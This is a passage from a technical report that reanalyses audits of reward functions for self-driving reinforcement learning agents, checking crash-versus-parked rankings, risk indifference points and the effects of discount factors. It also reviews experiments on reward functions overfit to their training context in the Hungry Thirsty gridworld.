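| Chen and colleagues, roundabout | 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | Crash |
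| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, CARLA | 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | Crash |
| Jaritz and colleagues, rally game | 9.87 km | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | Crash |
| CIRL, city | 1 km | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | Crash |
| Min and colleagues, highway | 1 km | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | Crash |
| Wang and colleagues, city | 1 km | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | Crash |
| Toromanoff and colleagues, city | 1 km | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | Crash |

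Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than the parked car. The group did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside their focus set, but after examining those papers' rewards, they expected a similar proportion to fail. The rally game is a special case, since they say a racing game should not be held to the safety standards of real roads.

Most of the seven functions reward speed or progress many times a second and penalise a collision once. CIRL, for instance, gives a car at 60 km/h 60 points at each of ten steps a second, or 18,000 points over half a kilometre. For a parked car to outscore one that crashes after driving that far, CIRL's penalty for hitting a vehicle would have to rise from 100 to more than 17,000. The penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 660 in the roundabout reward, and from 1 to 575 in the reward by Toromanoff and colleagues.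 These thresholds were calculated for this report using the group's assumptions. The roundabout reward also subtracts 0.1 at every step, so a crash can outscore staying parked even if the car makes no progress. A car parked for the full 50 seconds loses 50 points, while one that immediately leaves its lane and hits something loses only about 11.

Knox and colleagues invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the ranking to hold. Changing the assumed speed, at least, makes little difference to several of the reward functions. CIRL and the rally game reward the car in proportion to its speed at every step, so a slower car gets less reward per step but takes more steps, and its total over the same distance is the same.

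Recalculating all 27 returns from the published formulas confirms most of them. For the crash in *LeTS-Drive*, both the preprint and the journal version wrongly give −515.71. The penalty for a collision at a speed of v metres per second is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5). *LeTS-Drive* assumes the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second (40 metres in 29.6 seconds), which makes the penalty about 2,326. Penalties for time and acceleration over half the route add another 15.71, so the return should be about −2,342. The formula gives the printed number when v is zero. The paper's later calculations evidently used the correct value, since only −2,342 leads to the reported results.

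The other errors are tiny, and correcting them changes no ranking. For the highway reward, the formulas give 667.1 for the crash and 1,354.3 for the successful drive. Using a time step of 0.033 seconds instead of a thirtieth of a second, and mistakenly subtracting the 10-point collision penalty from the successful drive as well, reproduces the printed values. Toromanoff and colleagues subtract a point whenever an episode terminates, so their parked car should have 24 points, not 25.

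### A target speed that the agent sets

The result for Wang and colleagues is less secure, because it depends on an assumption about how fast the car is supposed to be going. Their agent makes a decision about once a second. Each time, it loses points equal to the gap between its actual speed and a target speed, in metres per second. It gains 7.5 points if no other vehicle is near, and a small further penalty shrinks as the car covers more ground. Knox and colleagues set the target at 60 km/h, or 16.67 metres per second, throughout the drive. Their parked car sits out a time limit of 360 seconds:

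| Contribution over 360 seconds | Target of 60 km/h | Target of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the target speed | −6,001.2 | 0 |
| Covering no ground | −360 | −360 |
| Keeping clear of other vehicles | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Running out of time | −50 | −50 |
| Return | −3,711.2 | 2,290 |

The second column of returns is a new calculation, supported by the original paper. According to Wang and colleagues, a decision to speed up or slow down sets the target speed a certain percentage above or below the car's current speed, and any other decision sets it equal to the current speed. A parked car's target speed is therefore always zero. This removes the largest penalty, so the parked car outscores both the crash (174.8) and the successful drive (549.6). It would outscore the crash with any target speed below about 21 km/h.

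Knox and colleagues describe the rule slightly differently, with the two decisions raising or lowering the target itself by a fixed percentage. This version does not fix the original result. If the percentage were 10, an agent that started with a target of 60 km/h and chose to slow down each second would lose only about 150 points in total for missing its target, and would finish with about 2,140.

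Taken literally, the rule in the original paper does not let a stationary car choose a higher target, so the code may have worked differently. The trained car did move, reaching its goal in more than 85 per cent of test runs in every town. Either the code had some minimum target or the car never learned in training that parking scores well. At the safest count, six of the nine functions score the crash higher and one is uncertain. The uncertain one is flawed on either reading, because a function that scores a parked car above a successful drive also ranks outcomes wrongly.

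The reward by Toromanoff and colleagues similarly depends on a termination rule. A parked car earns 0.25 points per step, and its total is only 25 because the group assumed that the episode ends after ten seconds at a standstill. If the car could stand still for four minutes, it would score more than the crash.

### From a ranking to a risk

A reward function that scores a parked car higher than a crash has passed an easy test, since nobody sets off on a trip that is certain to end in a collision. People do take trips that might end in one, unless the risk is too high. The second check calculates how likely a collision must be before the reward function scores staying at home higher than making the trip.

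It relies on the continuity axiom of utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, the axiom holds that there is some probability p at which a rational agent is indifferent between having the middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the good outcome with probability p and the bad one otherwise. For the three drives,

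G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

and solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

The reward of Isele and colleagues subtracts 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps, so a success scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A car that crashes halfway has used ten steps and scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. One that waits out the limit of 20 seconds uses 100 steps and scores −1. Then

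p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835

At this indifference point, the car crashes in 16.5 per cent of its attempts, or about one in six. If it crashes less often, the reward function scores driving above staying put.

To compare this with traffic statistics, the group converted it to kilometres per collision. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful drives, and the crash itself covers half a route, so

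km per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of route

For the junction, p/(1 − p) is about 5.06. The group estimated the route as six lanes wide, or 0.02 km, which gives 5.56 × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per collision.

The same steps for *LeTS-Drive* give

p = (−120 + 2,342) / (−31.42 + 2,342) ≈ 0.962

This is about 25 successful drives for every crash, or 1.02 km per collision on a 40-metre route. The misprinted return of −515.71 would have given 0.817 and about 0.2 km. The collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, so the result also depends heavily on the car's speed at impact. The group's figure of 1.35 metres per second is walking pace. Recalculating with a collision at 5 metres per second, and everything else unchanged, raises the distance per collision from 1.02 to about 11.5 km.

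By the group's figures, no probability solves the equation for the other seven functions, because the parked car scores lower than both a successful trip and a crash. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked, even if every trip ends in a collision.

### The comparison with a drunk teenager

Knox and colleagues plotted these distances beside crash rates for US drivers, using rates by age from a 2017 report by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They chose drivers aged 50 to 60, who drive the furthest between police-reported crashes, and those aged 16 and 17, who drive the shortest distance. To estimate the rate for a drunk driver of 16 or 17, they multiplied that age group's risk by 37. Peck and colleagues had estimated in 2007 that a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 per cent or more multiplies the risk of a crash by this amount.

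None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than the estimate for a drunk teenager. The strictest, from *LeTS-Drive*, would still score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager. The junction reward would still do so at about 18,000 times the teenager's crash rate. Working backwards from the *LeTS-Drive* ratio gives an estimate of roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one.

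The group treats the two teenage rates as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts, since the law lets people drive at 16 but forbids drunk driving. They acknowledge that the estimate is crude. It assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk of the youngest drivers by the same factor as in Peck's estimate. Police reports also miss many minor collisions, while a bump at walking pace counts in *LeTS-Drive*. If the police heard about only one crash in ten, the ratio of 2,000 would fall to 200, which is still far more than the public would accept.

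### What the short routes do to the figures

The length of the route has a larger effect. A function that allows one crash in six attempts has a figure of 0.11 km mostly because each attempt covers only 20 metres. With the same returns and 1 km routes, the figures would be about 6 km for Isele and colleagues and 26 km for *LeTS-Drive*, whose ratio would fall from 2,000 to about 80.

Crashes per kilometre are also an awkward measure for a junction, because a junction is one of the most dangerous parts of a trip and traffic statistics average over long stretches of easy road. Crashes per crossing avoid this problem, and the reward function does no better on that measure. A commuter who accepted a one-in-six risk of crashing at each of 20 such junctions a day would have about three collisions daily. The gap remains without the kilometre figures, which make it look more exact than it is.

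Holding the returns fixed is unrealistic anyway, because a longer drive takes more time and both functions charge for time. Suppose that the driving time, the number of accelerations and the time limit all grow in proportion to the route. New arithmetic then gives these returns for 1 km:

| Reward function | Crashes halfway | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues | −15 | −50 |
| *LeTS-Drive* | −2,719 | −3,000 |

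Both functions now score the crash higher than the parked car. They passed the first check only because a car on a short route has little time to accumulate penalties for waiting. With a longer time limit on the original routes, the parked car would also score lower than the crash, after about three and a half minutes at the junction and 39 minutes in the crowd.

Neither reward was designed for a kilometre of road, so it would be unfair to fault the papers for this. But anyone who reuses one of these functions for longer trips should recalculate the returns first, because a collision penalty that was large enough for the original task may be too small for the new one.

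### A flawless driver would not crash

One could object that the tests concern a choice no good driver faces. All nine functions score the successful drive higher than the crash, so an agent that could always reach its destination safely would have no reason to crash. A better learning algorithm should bring the agent closer to that ability.

This is correct, and it limits what the preference test can show. A failed test shows how the function trades risk against progress when the agent cannot have both, but it does not predict that a trained car will look for something to hit. Under CIRL, a car that crashes halfway on a fraction q of its trips has an expected return of 36,000 − 19,100q, which is positive for every q from 0 to 1. The function therefore scores driving above parking in any weather and at any level of skill. An agent that maximised this return would never stay parked because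 of ice on the road, as human drivers sometimes do.

On the hardest task, under the conditions it had trained in, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' reinforcement learning agent hit a static object every 0.42 km on average and another car every 0.58 km. They attribute its weak performance to a brittle algorithm, too little tuning and the difficulty of urban driving. They may be right, but their results do not separate those causes from the effect of the reward function. The function does score driving this poor well above leaving the car parked.

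Comparing the crash with a car that stops safely at the same halfway point and stays there until the episode ends helps to separate a weak collision penalty from a strong reward for progress. Both cars have made the same progress, and people would surely choose the safe stop. Knox and colleagues did not calculate this comparison, but their assumptions are enough to do so for five of the seven functions that failed.

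| Reward function | Crashes halfway | Stops safely halfway |
|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 16,900 | 18,000 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 624 |
| Jaritz and colleagues | 532,980 | 532,980 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 500 |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | 575 |

CIRL's reward and the one by Toromanoff and colleagues rank this pair correctly, but both give more for completing half a route than for avoiding a collision. The rally reward has no collision penalty, so the two drives tie. CARLA's reward ranks them in the wrong order by one point, because the crashing car still gets 3 points for its speed when the episode ends. If the simulator measures speed after the impact, the car doesn't get those points and the order is correct.

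The roundabout reward is the most worrying of the five, because even a perfect optimiser could have a reason to crash. The car loses one point for each second it waits and 11 points once if it crashes. If it expects to be stuck for the rest of the episode and more than 11 seconds remain, it therefore scores higher by crashing.

### A car that learns never to move

The other objection, a practical one, is that if the collision penalty is too large, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that its best option is to stand still. It then gathers no more driving experience and never improves.

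Suppose a success is worth 1 point, a parked car 0 and a crash −C. A beginner that crashes in half its attempts has an expected return of 0.5 − 0.5C, so driving beats parking only if C is less than 1. An expert that crashes once in a thousand attempts does better by driving as long as C is less than 999. No single value of C suits both, because at 500 the beginner soon stops driving, and at 1 the expert has hardly any reason to drive more carefully.

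Matching human standards would take very large penalties on this scale. By a new calculation, CARLA's reward would have to give a crash on a 1 km route a return of about −2 million before its indifference point matched even the drunk teenager. A designer who wanted the car to move would understandably choose a smaller penalty.

Knox and colleagues reply that the agent can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Wang and colleagues did this by first training their agent to imitate human decisions in a simpler simulator, then continuing with reinforcement learning in CARLA. An agent that started from random behaviour mostly followed the route without changing lanes, while the pretrained agent earned more reward and was still improving after 6,000 episodes. This is some evidence that pretraining helps, but the collision penalty was 50 points, so the experiment does not show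 that pretraining would be enough with a penalty thousands of times larger.

The group also suggests raising the collision penalty during training. The designer first defines a true reward that reflects the risk tolerance people want on real roads. Training begins with a much lower weight on collisions so that an unskilled agent can practise, and the weight rises to its true value as the agent improves. This temporary reduction is a form of reward shaping. It doesn't change which policies are best, because the agent finishes training on the true reward.

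Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule. Its guarantee concerns which policies are best, and an agent may still stop moving if the penalty rises faster than its skill. But the objection is about training, and at most it justifies leniency while the agent is learning. If a paper reported its true reward separately from its training schedule, an auditor could apply both checks to the true reward, and the designer could still make early training as lenient as necessary.

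## What the discount factor changes

Knox and colleagues ranked drives by plain sums of reward, but nine of their ten focus papers trained the agent on discounted sums. Discounting can change how drives rank, so the ranking they checked may differ from the one implied by the agent's training objective. How fair the audit was to those papers depends partly on what the discount factor γ is meant to represent and partly on whether discounting would have changed the results.

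### Part of the task or part of the method

The formal definition of a reinforcement learning task includes γ alongside the states, actions and reward function. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, describe γ as the decision maker's preference for current rewards over later ones, but add that in some applications it is merely an artificial parameter that helps the algorithm converge or makes its estimates less noisy. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, note that γ is formally part of the environment, but think it can equally be considered a setting of the learning algorithm, because people usually choose it to give the algorithm a workable horizon.

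Much of the practice fits the second view. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, says that γ should ideally come from the task, but that deep reinforcement learning is generally much more stable with γ below 1, even when the objective has no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports the same trade-off in its experiments, where larger values of γ helped with long-term planning but made learning less stable. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) suggests raising γ during training, which would be odd if γ were part of the problem. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the evaluation discount factor its own symbol, so that the learner can use a different value.

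If γ is part of the training method, an auditor should judge the reward function by undiscounted sums, at least for tasks that end, and treat a short-sighted policy as a fault of training. If γ is part of the task, the auditor has to discount, because the undiscounted sum isn't what the designer asked for. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, given a reward function and a γ, one can construct a different reward function that has the same best policies at any other γ between 0 and 1. This supports publishing γ with the reward function, because the reward function alone doesn't determine which behaviour is best.

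The method view is more convincing for the driving papers. Eight of the ten focus papers used γ = 0.99 (in CARLA's case, probably), although their time steps ranged from a thirtieth of a second to two seconds. Designers with a real preference about time would have needed a different γ for each time-step length.

### How many seconds ahead

The effective horizon is a rough measure of how far ahead a discounted return reaches:

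effective horizon = 1/(1 − γ) steps

The horizon is the sum of the weights that discounting gives to the rewards at each step, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so an agent that earns 1 point per step forever has a discounted return equal to the horizon. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away has about 37 per cent of its full weight, and one 300 steps away has about 5 per cent.

Multiplying the horizon in steps by the length of a step in seconds gives the horizon in seconds. The table lists the results for the focus papers, based on the details that Knox and colleagues collected.

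| Focus paper | γ | Step at which γ applies | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LeTS-Drive*, crowds | 1 | 0.1 s | Unlimited |
| Highway lane changes | 0.99 | 2 s | 200 s |
| Wang and colleagues, city | 0.99 | About 1 s | 100 s |
| Chen and colleagues, roundabout | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 40 s |
| Isele and colleagues, junctions | 0.99 | 0.2 s | 20 s |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, CARLA | 0.99 (probable) | 0.1 s (presumed) | 10 s |
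| Toromanoff and colleagues, city | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 10 s |
| Jaritz and colleagues, rally game | 0.99 | 0.033 s | 3.3 s |
| Min and colleagues, highway | 0.99 | 0.033 s (assumed) | 3.3 s |
| CIRL, city | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 1 s |

A discount factor of 0.99 gives horizons from 3.3 to 200 seconds, depending on the time step, so readers cannot interpret a discount factor reported without one. A designer who changes the time step also has to change γ to keep the same horizon. A γ of 0.99 at 0.1 seconds corresponds to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, at two seconds.

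The time step a paper states may not be the interval at which the discount applies. The roundabout simulator advances every 0.1 seconds, but the agent chooses an action, and the discount applies, only every 0.4 seconds, so the horizon is 40 seconds, not 10. In the junction task, some actions last two, four or eight steps. If the algorithm discounted once per action, its horizon was longer than the 20 seconds in the table. For the highway paper by Min and colleagues, the horizon in seconds is unknown because the length of a step is unknown.

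CIRL's horizon is short. In one second at 60 km/h, a car covers about 17 metres, which is less than it usually needs to stop.

### The nine rankings, discounted

The returns below were calculated for this report. They use Knox and colleagues' assumptions about routes, speeds and time limits, and apply each paper's own γ from the start of the drive. For Wang and colleagues, they assume a target speed of 60 km/h, as the group did.

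| Reward function | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Succeeds | Higher of crash and parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LeTS-Drive* (γ = 1, unchanged) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.42 | Parked |
| Isele and colleagues | −9.23 | −0.63 | 0.64 | Parked |
| Chen and colleagues | 520 | −29 | 914 | Crash |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 161 | 0 | 169 | Crash |
| Jaritz and colleagues | 7,288 | 0 | 7,288 | Crash |
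| CIRL | 600 | 0 | 600 | Crash |
| Min and colleagues | 100.2 | 0 | 100.3 | Crash |
| Wang and colleagues | 158 | −991 | 395 | Crash |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 99.8 | 15.5 | 100 | Crash |

None of the nine orderings reverses, so the audit's main finding doesn't depend on the dispute about γ. A designer cannot rebut the finding by pointing out that the agent was trained on discounted rewards.

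For the seven functions that fail, no γ between 0 and 1 could put the parked car ahead of the crashing car. The crashing car receives its reward early and its penalty at the end, and its running total stays ahead of the parked car's at every step, even after the penalty. Discounting gives later steps less weight, so it can only shrink the penalty relative to the earlier reward. The exception is the reward by Wang and colleagues if a parked car's target speed is zero, as their paper implies. The parked car then scores 631 at their γ of 0.99 and still beats both moving cars, but at 0.9 it would score 65 and the crashing car 69.

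The indifference point for the junction reward moves a little, from about 0.83 to 0.87:

p = (−0.634 + 9.231) / (0.644 + 9.231) ≈ 0.87

With discounting, the function scores driving above waiting only if the car crashes in fewer than about one in eight attempts, instead of one in six. The threshold is slightly stricter because discounting reduces the penalty for waiting, which builds up over 20 seconds, more than the penalty for crashing, which comes after two.

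Discounting matters more if someone reuses the junction reward on a longer route, because auditors who discount and auditors who don't would then reach opposite conclusions. With plain sums, the crash (−15) scores higher than the parked car (−50) when the task is stretched to 1 km. At a γ of 0.99, the returns are −1.06 and −1.00, so the parked car still scores higher. The penalty for waiting is 0.01 per step, so with a horizon of 100 steps even an endless wait loses only 1 point.

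The table also shows that some of these returns barely distinguish a crash from a success. Under CIRL, a crash 30 seconds ahead has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ when the car sets off, and both drives have a return of 600. The collision penalty would have to be about 3 × 10¹⁶ for the parked car to outscore the crash, compared with about 17,000 without discounting.

Discounting a distant collision matters less than it might seem, because the agent chooses again at every step. The successful drive and the crash are identical for the first half of the route, so the difference between their returns at the start is the difference at the point where they diverge, multiplied by a tiny weight. This weight shrinks the difference without changing its sign. To find out whether the agent has a reason to avoid a collision, an auditor has to start summing the rewards close to the collision.

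### A second and a half before impact

Suppose a car trained on CIRL's reward is about to hit something in its own lane, so that only the 100-point collision penalty applies. It earns 60 points per step at 60 km/h. If the impact is two steps away, or 0.2 seconds, driving on gives

60 + 0.9 × 60 − 0.9 × 100 = 24

while stopping dead and never moving again gives 0. The crash scores higher, and it does so from any greater distance too. But discounting isn't to blame, since the plain sum is also positive (120 − 100 = 20), and the comparison is unfair to braking. A real driver stops, waits for the road to clear and drives on. If the car could stop instantly and be back at 60 km/h within three seconds, stopping would score higher than the crash.

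A car cannot stop instantly, so a fair test compares braking with holding speed at the last moment when braking can still prevent a crash. At a steady deceleration of about 5.6 metres per second squared, a car at 60 km/h needs three seconds and 25 metres to stop. If it holds its speed, it covers the same 25 metres in 1.5 seconds and crashes.

| From 25 metres before the obstacle | Plain sum | CIRL's γ of 0.9 |
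|---|---|---|
| Drives on and crashes | 800 | 454 |
| Brakes and never moves again | 900 | 418 |
| Brakes, then is back at 60 km/h at once, with 500 m to go | 18,900 | 443 |

In this case, discounting changes which car scores higher. Without it, rewarding speed amounts to rewarding distance, so both cars earn 900 points for the 25 metres and the crashing car then loses 100. At a γ of 0.9, the crashing car benefits from collecting its points in half the time, and this outweighs the discounted penalty. Even an impossibly quick restart doesn't make up for that advantage.

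The result depends on how quickly the car can stop. If it can stop in two seconds, close to the limit on a dry road, crashing scores 352 and stopping permanently scores 350, so braking scores higher if the car restarts promptly. An agent that sees the obstacle early might also avoid the choice by slowing down gently. The calculation reveals a conflict that the undiscounted sums hide, though it doesn't prove that CIRL's trained car would choose to crash. A collision penalty of about 256 would easily fix the conflict, because braking would then score higher even if the car never moved again.

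Discounting does not fix the roundabout reward either. A stuck car can still score higher by crashing, but only if its remaining wait would exceed about 13 seconds, compared with 11 without discounting.

### Where the best policy switches

One reward function can produce several rankings, as with the toy car that earns a point for every step nearer its destination. The circling car repeatedly moves east, north, west, then south.

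| Drive | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the destination | 20 | 18.7 | 14.3 | 5.8 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers five blocks, then crashes | −5 | −4.6 | −3.2 | 0.1 |
| Circles a block for 60 steps | 30 | 22.6 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Wanders for 50 steps, then goes straight | 45 | 31.1 | 10.3 | 2.6 |

At 0.95 the loophole disappears, because circling earns points too slowly to compete with arriving promptly. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) offers a similar hypothesis about agents that trace nerve fibres through brain scans. Most of its agents ended up with a γ between 0.5 and 0.85, and it suggests that such low values may stop them from looping to collect more reward. But in the toy example, lowering γ to 0.8 makes the crash score higher than the parked car.

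In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the discounted return of any fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is another such ratio, which can cross zero only finitely often. Feinberg and He (2026) state in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the range of γ from 0 to 1 therefore divides into finitely many intervals, and the set of best policies stays the same within each. They call the values where it changes irregular points. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the set can change in a deterministic environment if and only if the agent can be made to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, as a car does when deciding whether to brake.

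*Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives conditions under which the best action, measured on a scale, never decreases as γ increases. Under those conditions, an auditor who found the same best policy at two values of γ could infer that it is also best at every value between them. But there is no obvious reason to expect a reward that combines speed, lane position and collisions to meet those conditions.

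Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite problem has a Blackwell discount factor, below 1, such that any policy that is best at some γ above it remains best as γ approaches 1. This threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites problems with n states in which the corresponding horizon is of the order of 2 to the power n/3, or around a million steps for 60 states. These are constructed worst cases, and a driving simulator is not a small finite problem, so the results cannot be used to find the values of γ at which a simulator's best policy changes. But because the threshold can be so high, 0.99 cannot be assumed to be close enough to 1. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) also warns that policies that are best at a small γ can be very poor at a large one.

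### Reporting both rankings

An auditor can avoid choosing between discounted and undiscounted sums by ranking each pair of drives both ways, using the γ from training for the discounted sums, and stating the horizon in seconds. Some pairs should diverge at the start, such as crashing and staying parked, and others just before danger, at the last point where braking would help. Each discounted sum should begin where the two drives diverge, because otherwise discounting can shrink a real difference until rounding hides it.

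If the plain and discounted sums both rank a pair as people do, or both rank it the other way, the status of γ doesn't affect the verdict. If only the plain sum is correct, as with braking under CIRL, the designer should lengthen the horizon or raise the penalty before training. If only the discounted sum is correct, as with the circling car at 0.95, the reward function has a loophole that its γ masks, and the loophole will return when anyone reuses the function with a longer horizon.

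## Experiments on rewards tuned by trial and error

Booth and colleagues ran the first experiments on the consequences of trial-and-error reward design. Three of the six researchers had also worked on the driving audit, so the study is not independent of it, but it uses a different kind of evidence.

They also surveyed 24 practitioners from two universities and the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest one by trial and error, as the driving researchers had. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, and 15 by plotting a measure of performance. Only two scored example trajectories, which is how an auditor finds a reversed preference ordering. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent's performance had stalled, and seven because it had found a loophole. Fifteen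 had started from a reward function that somebody else wrote, so an overfit reward could easily spread. The sample is small and the respondents volunteered, so these proportions are rough.

### An agent that has to eat and drink

The experiments use Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. The grid is 4×4 or 6×6, with a few walls, food in one corner and water in another. Every episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it sates hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water. After drinking, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty again, and walks back to the water.

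The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The task metric, written as (a, b, c, d), is the reward function (0, 0, 1, 1). A designer who wants to encourage drinking might raise b above a, which is a form of shaping.

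Booth and colleagues borrow their definition of overfitting from supervised learning, where a model is overfit if it does better than a rival on the training data and worse on other data. Here the equivalent of the data is a learning context, meaning an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward function r₁ is overfit to a context if some other reward function r₂ exists for which two inequalities hold:

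- agents trained in that context score higher on the task metric with r₁ than with r₂
- agents trained across a wider range of contexts score lower, on average, with r₁ than with r₂

The definition sets no minimum size for either difference, and the result depends on which contexts the range includes, so almost any carefully tuned reward might count as slightly overfit. The important questions in practice are how large the differences are and how often they occur.

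### Five thousand rewards

To find out, Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values from −1 to 1. They dropped combinations that reward being hungry but not thirsty at least as much as being fed, which left 5,196 reward functions. (Read literally, their rule leaves 3,996, so the code may have applied a looser one.) They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state. They did this with the discount factor γ at 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and with the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience moves an estimate, at 0.05 and 0.25. An agent's score was its total number of fed steps over all 2,000 training episodes (400,000 steps), so it depended on how fast the agent learned as well as how well it behaved in the end.

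Their weakest hypothesis was that a reward function can work in one context and fail in another. They picked the most extreme cases and trained 1,000 more agents on each. With the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), agents averaged about 94,300 fed steps at a discount factor (γ) of 0.8 but only 12,600 at 0.99. With (−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5), agents averaged about 99,100 fed steps at 0.99 but only 9,900 at 0.5.

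The paper treats both as overfitting, but the causes seem to differ. Every episode has the same length, so adding 1 to all four numbers of the first reward doesn't change how it ranks policies. That gives (0, 0, 0, 1.1), which is nonzero only when the agent is fed and not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is the intended one at either γ, so an auditor who compared returns would find nothing wrong with the reward function, and the failure at 0.99 must come from learning. One plausible reason is that an agent that receives −1 at nearly every step has to learn estimates near −100 when γ is 0.99, but only near −5 when γ is 0.8.

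The other reward does rank policies wrongly when γ is low. The penalty per step is 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but 0.1 for being hungry and not thirsty, so a drink makes the next few steps worse. According to a calculation made for this report, if γ is 0.5 and the food is five steps from the water, the shortest distance on the larger grid, never drinking gives a discounted return of −0.10. Drinking and then reaching the food without getting thirsty gives about −0.18, so the reward ranks it below never drinking. An auditor could discover this on paper, but only by using the right discount factor.

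### Which reward is best, and whether rankings agree

Booth and colleagues next tested the hypothesis that the best reward function in one context may not be the best in another. They retested the top three reward functions from each context in another context, against that context's best, again with 1,000 agents each. The context's own best reward function did better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

In both exceptions, the reward function (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5), which had won at a γ of 0.99, beat the original winner at another γ, by about 107,300 to 87,700 at 0.8 and by 100,700 to 98,700 at 0.5. It was therefore the best of the retested functions at every discount factor. Adding 0.05 to each of its numbers and dividing by 0.55 gives (0, 0, 1, 1), so it is the task metric on a different scale. The functions it beat had probably been lucky in their first ten runs, which can easily happen with 5,196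 candidates.

Its advantage disappeared when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25. Its score fell from about 98,100 to 53,800, below the 76,700 scored by (−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05). This is clearer evidence of overfitting than the discount-factor results, because the learning rate is purely a setting of the algorithm and cannot change which policy is best.

Comparing algorithms took more computing time, so the researchers used 107 reward functions that practitioners had written during the study described below. In easy layouts, the best policy under each of the 107 was the right one. The researchers trained agents with Q-learning and three algorithms based on neural networks. DDQN estimates returns much as Q-learning does, while A2C and PPO adjust a policy directly. The reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1) averaged 232,055 fed steps out of a million with DDQN, but 107 fed steps with A2C. The best of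 the reward functions for both A2C and PPO was the task metric itself, (0, 0, 1, 1). In each of the other five pairs of algorithms, the best reward function for one differed from the best for the other.

The strongest hypothesis was that the rankings of reward functions in different contexts are unrelated. The measure is Kendall's tau, which compares how two contexts order each pair of reward functions. It is 1 if the contexts agree on every pair, −1 if they agree on none, and 0 if they agree on half.

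| Contexts compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| γ of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ of 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ of 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

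These values are very low. A tau of 0.07 means that two contexts rank a pair of reward functions in the same order about 53 or 54 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. The estimates are rough with 107 functions, but a strong correlation would still have shown up.

Booth and colleagues do not report how closely rankings would match if they repeated all the training in the same context, so the table has no baseline. If ten agents per reward function give a noisy average, tau will be low even if the context makes no difference. The averages do seem very noisy. When the researchers trained 30 more agents on the reward that had scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, the averages were about 138,900 and 15,000. The gap was still significant but had shrunk by nearly half. The layout may add to the noise. A calculation made for this report found that a perfect agent on the larger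 grid is fed on about 39 per cent of steps when food and water are five steps apart, and on about 10 per cent when they are 16 apart. If the layout changed from agent to agent, as it did in the study with people, ten agents would be too few to average this out. The experiments do establish that some rewards work far better in one context than in another, but the claim that rankings hardly carry over at all may be overstated.

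### Thirty practitioners and an hour each

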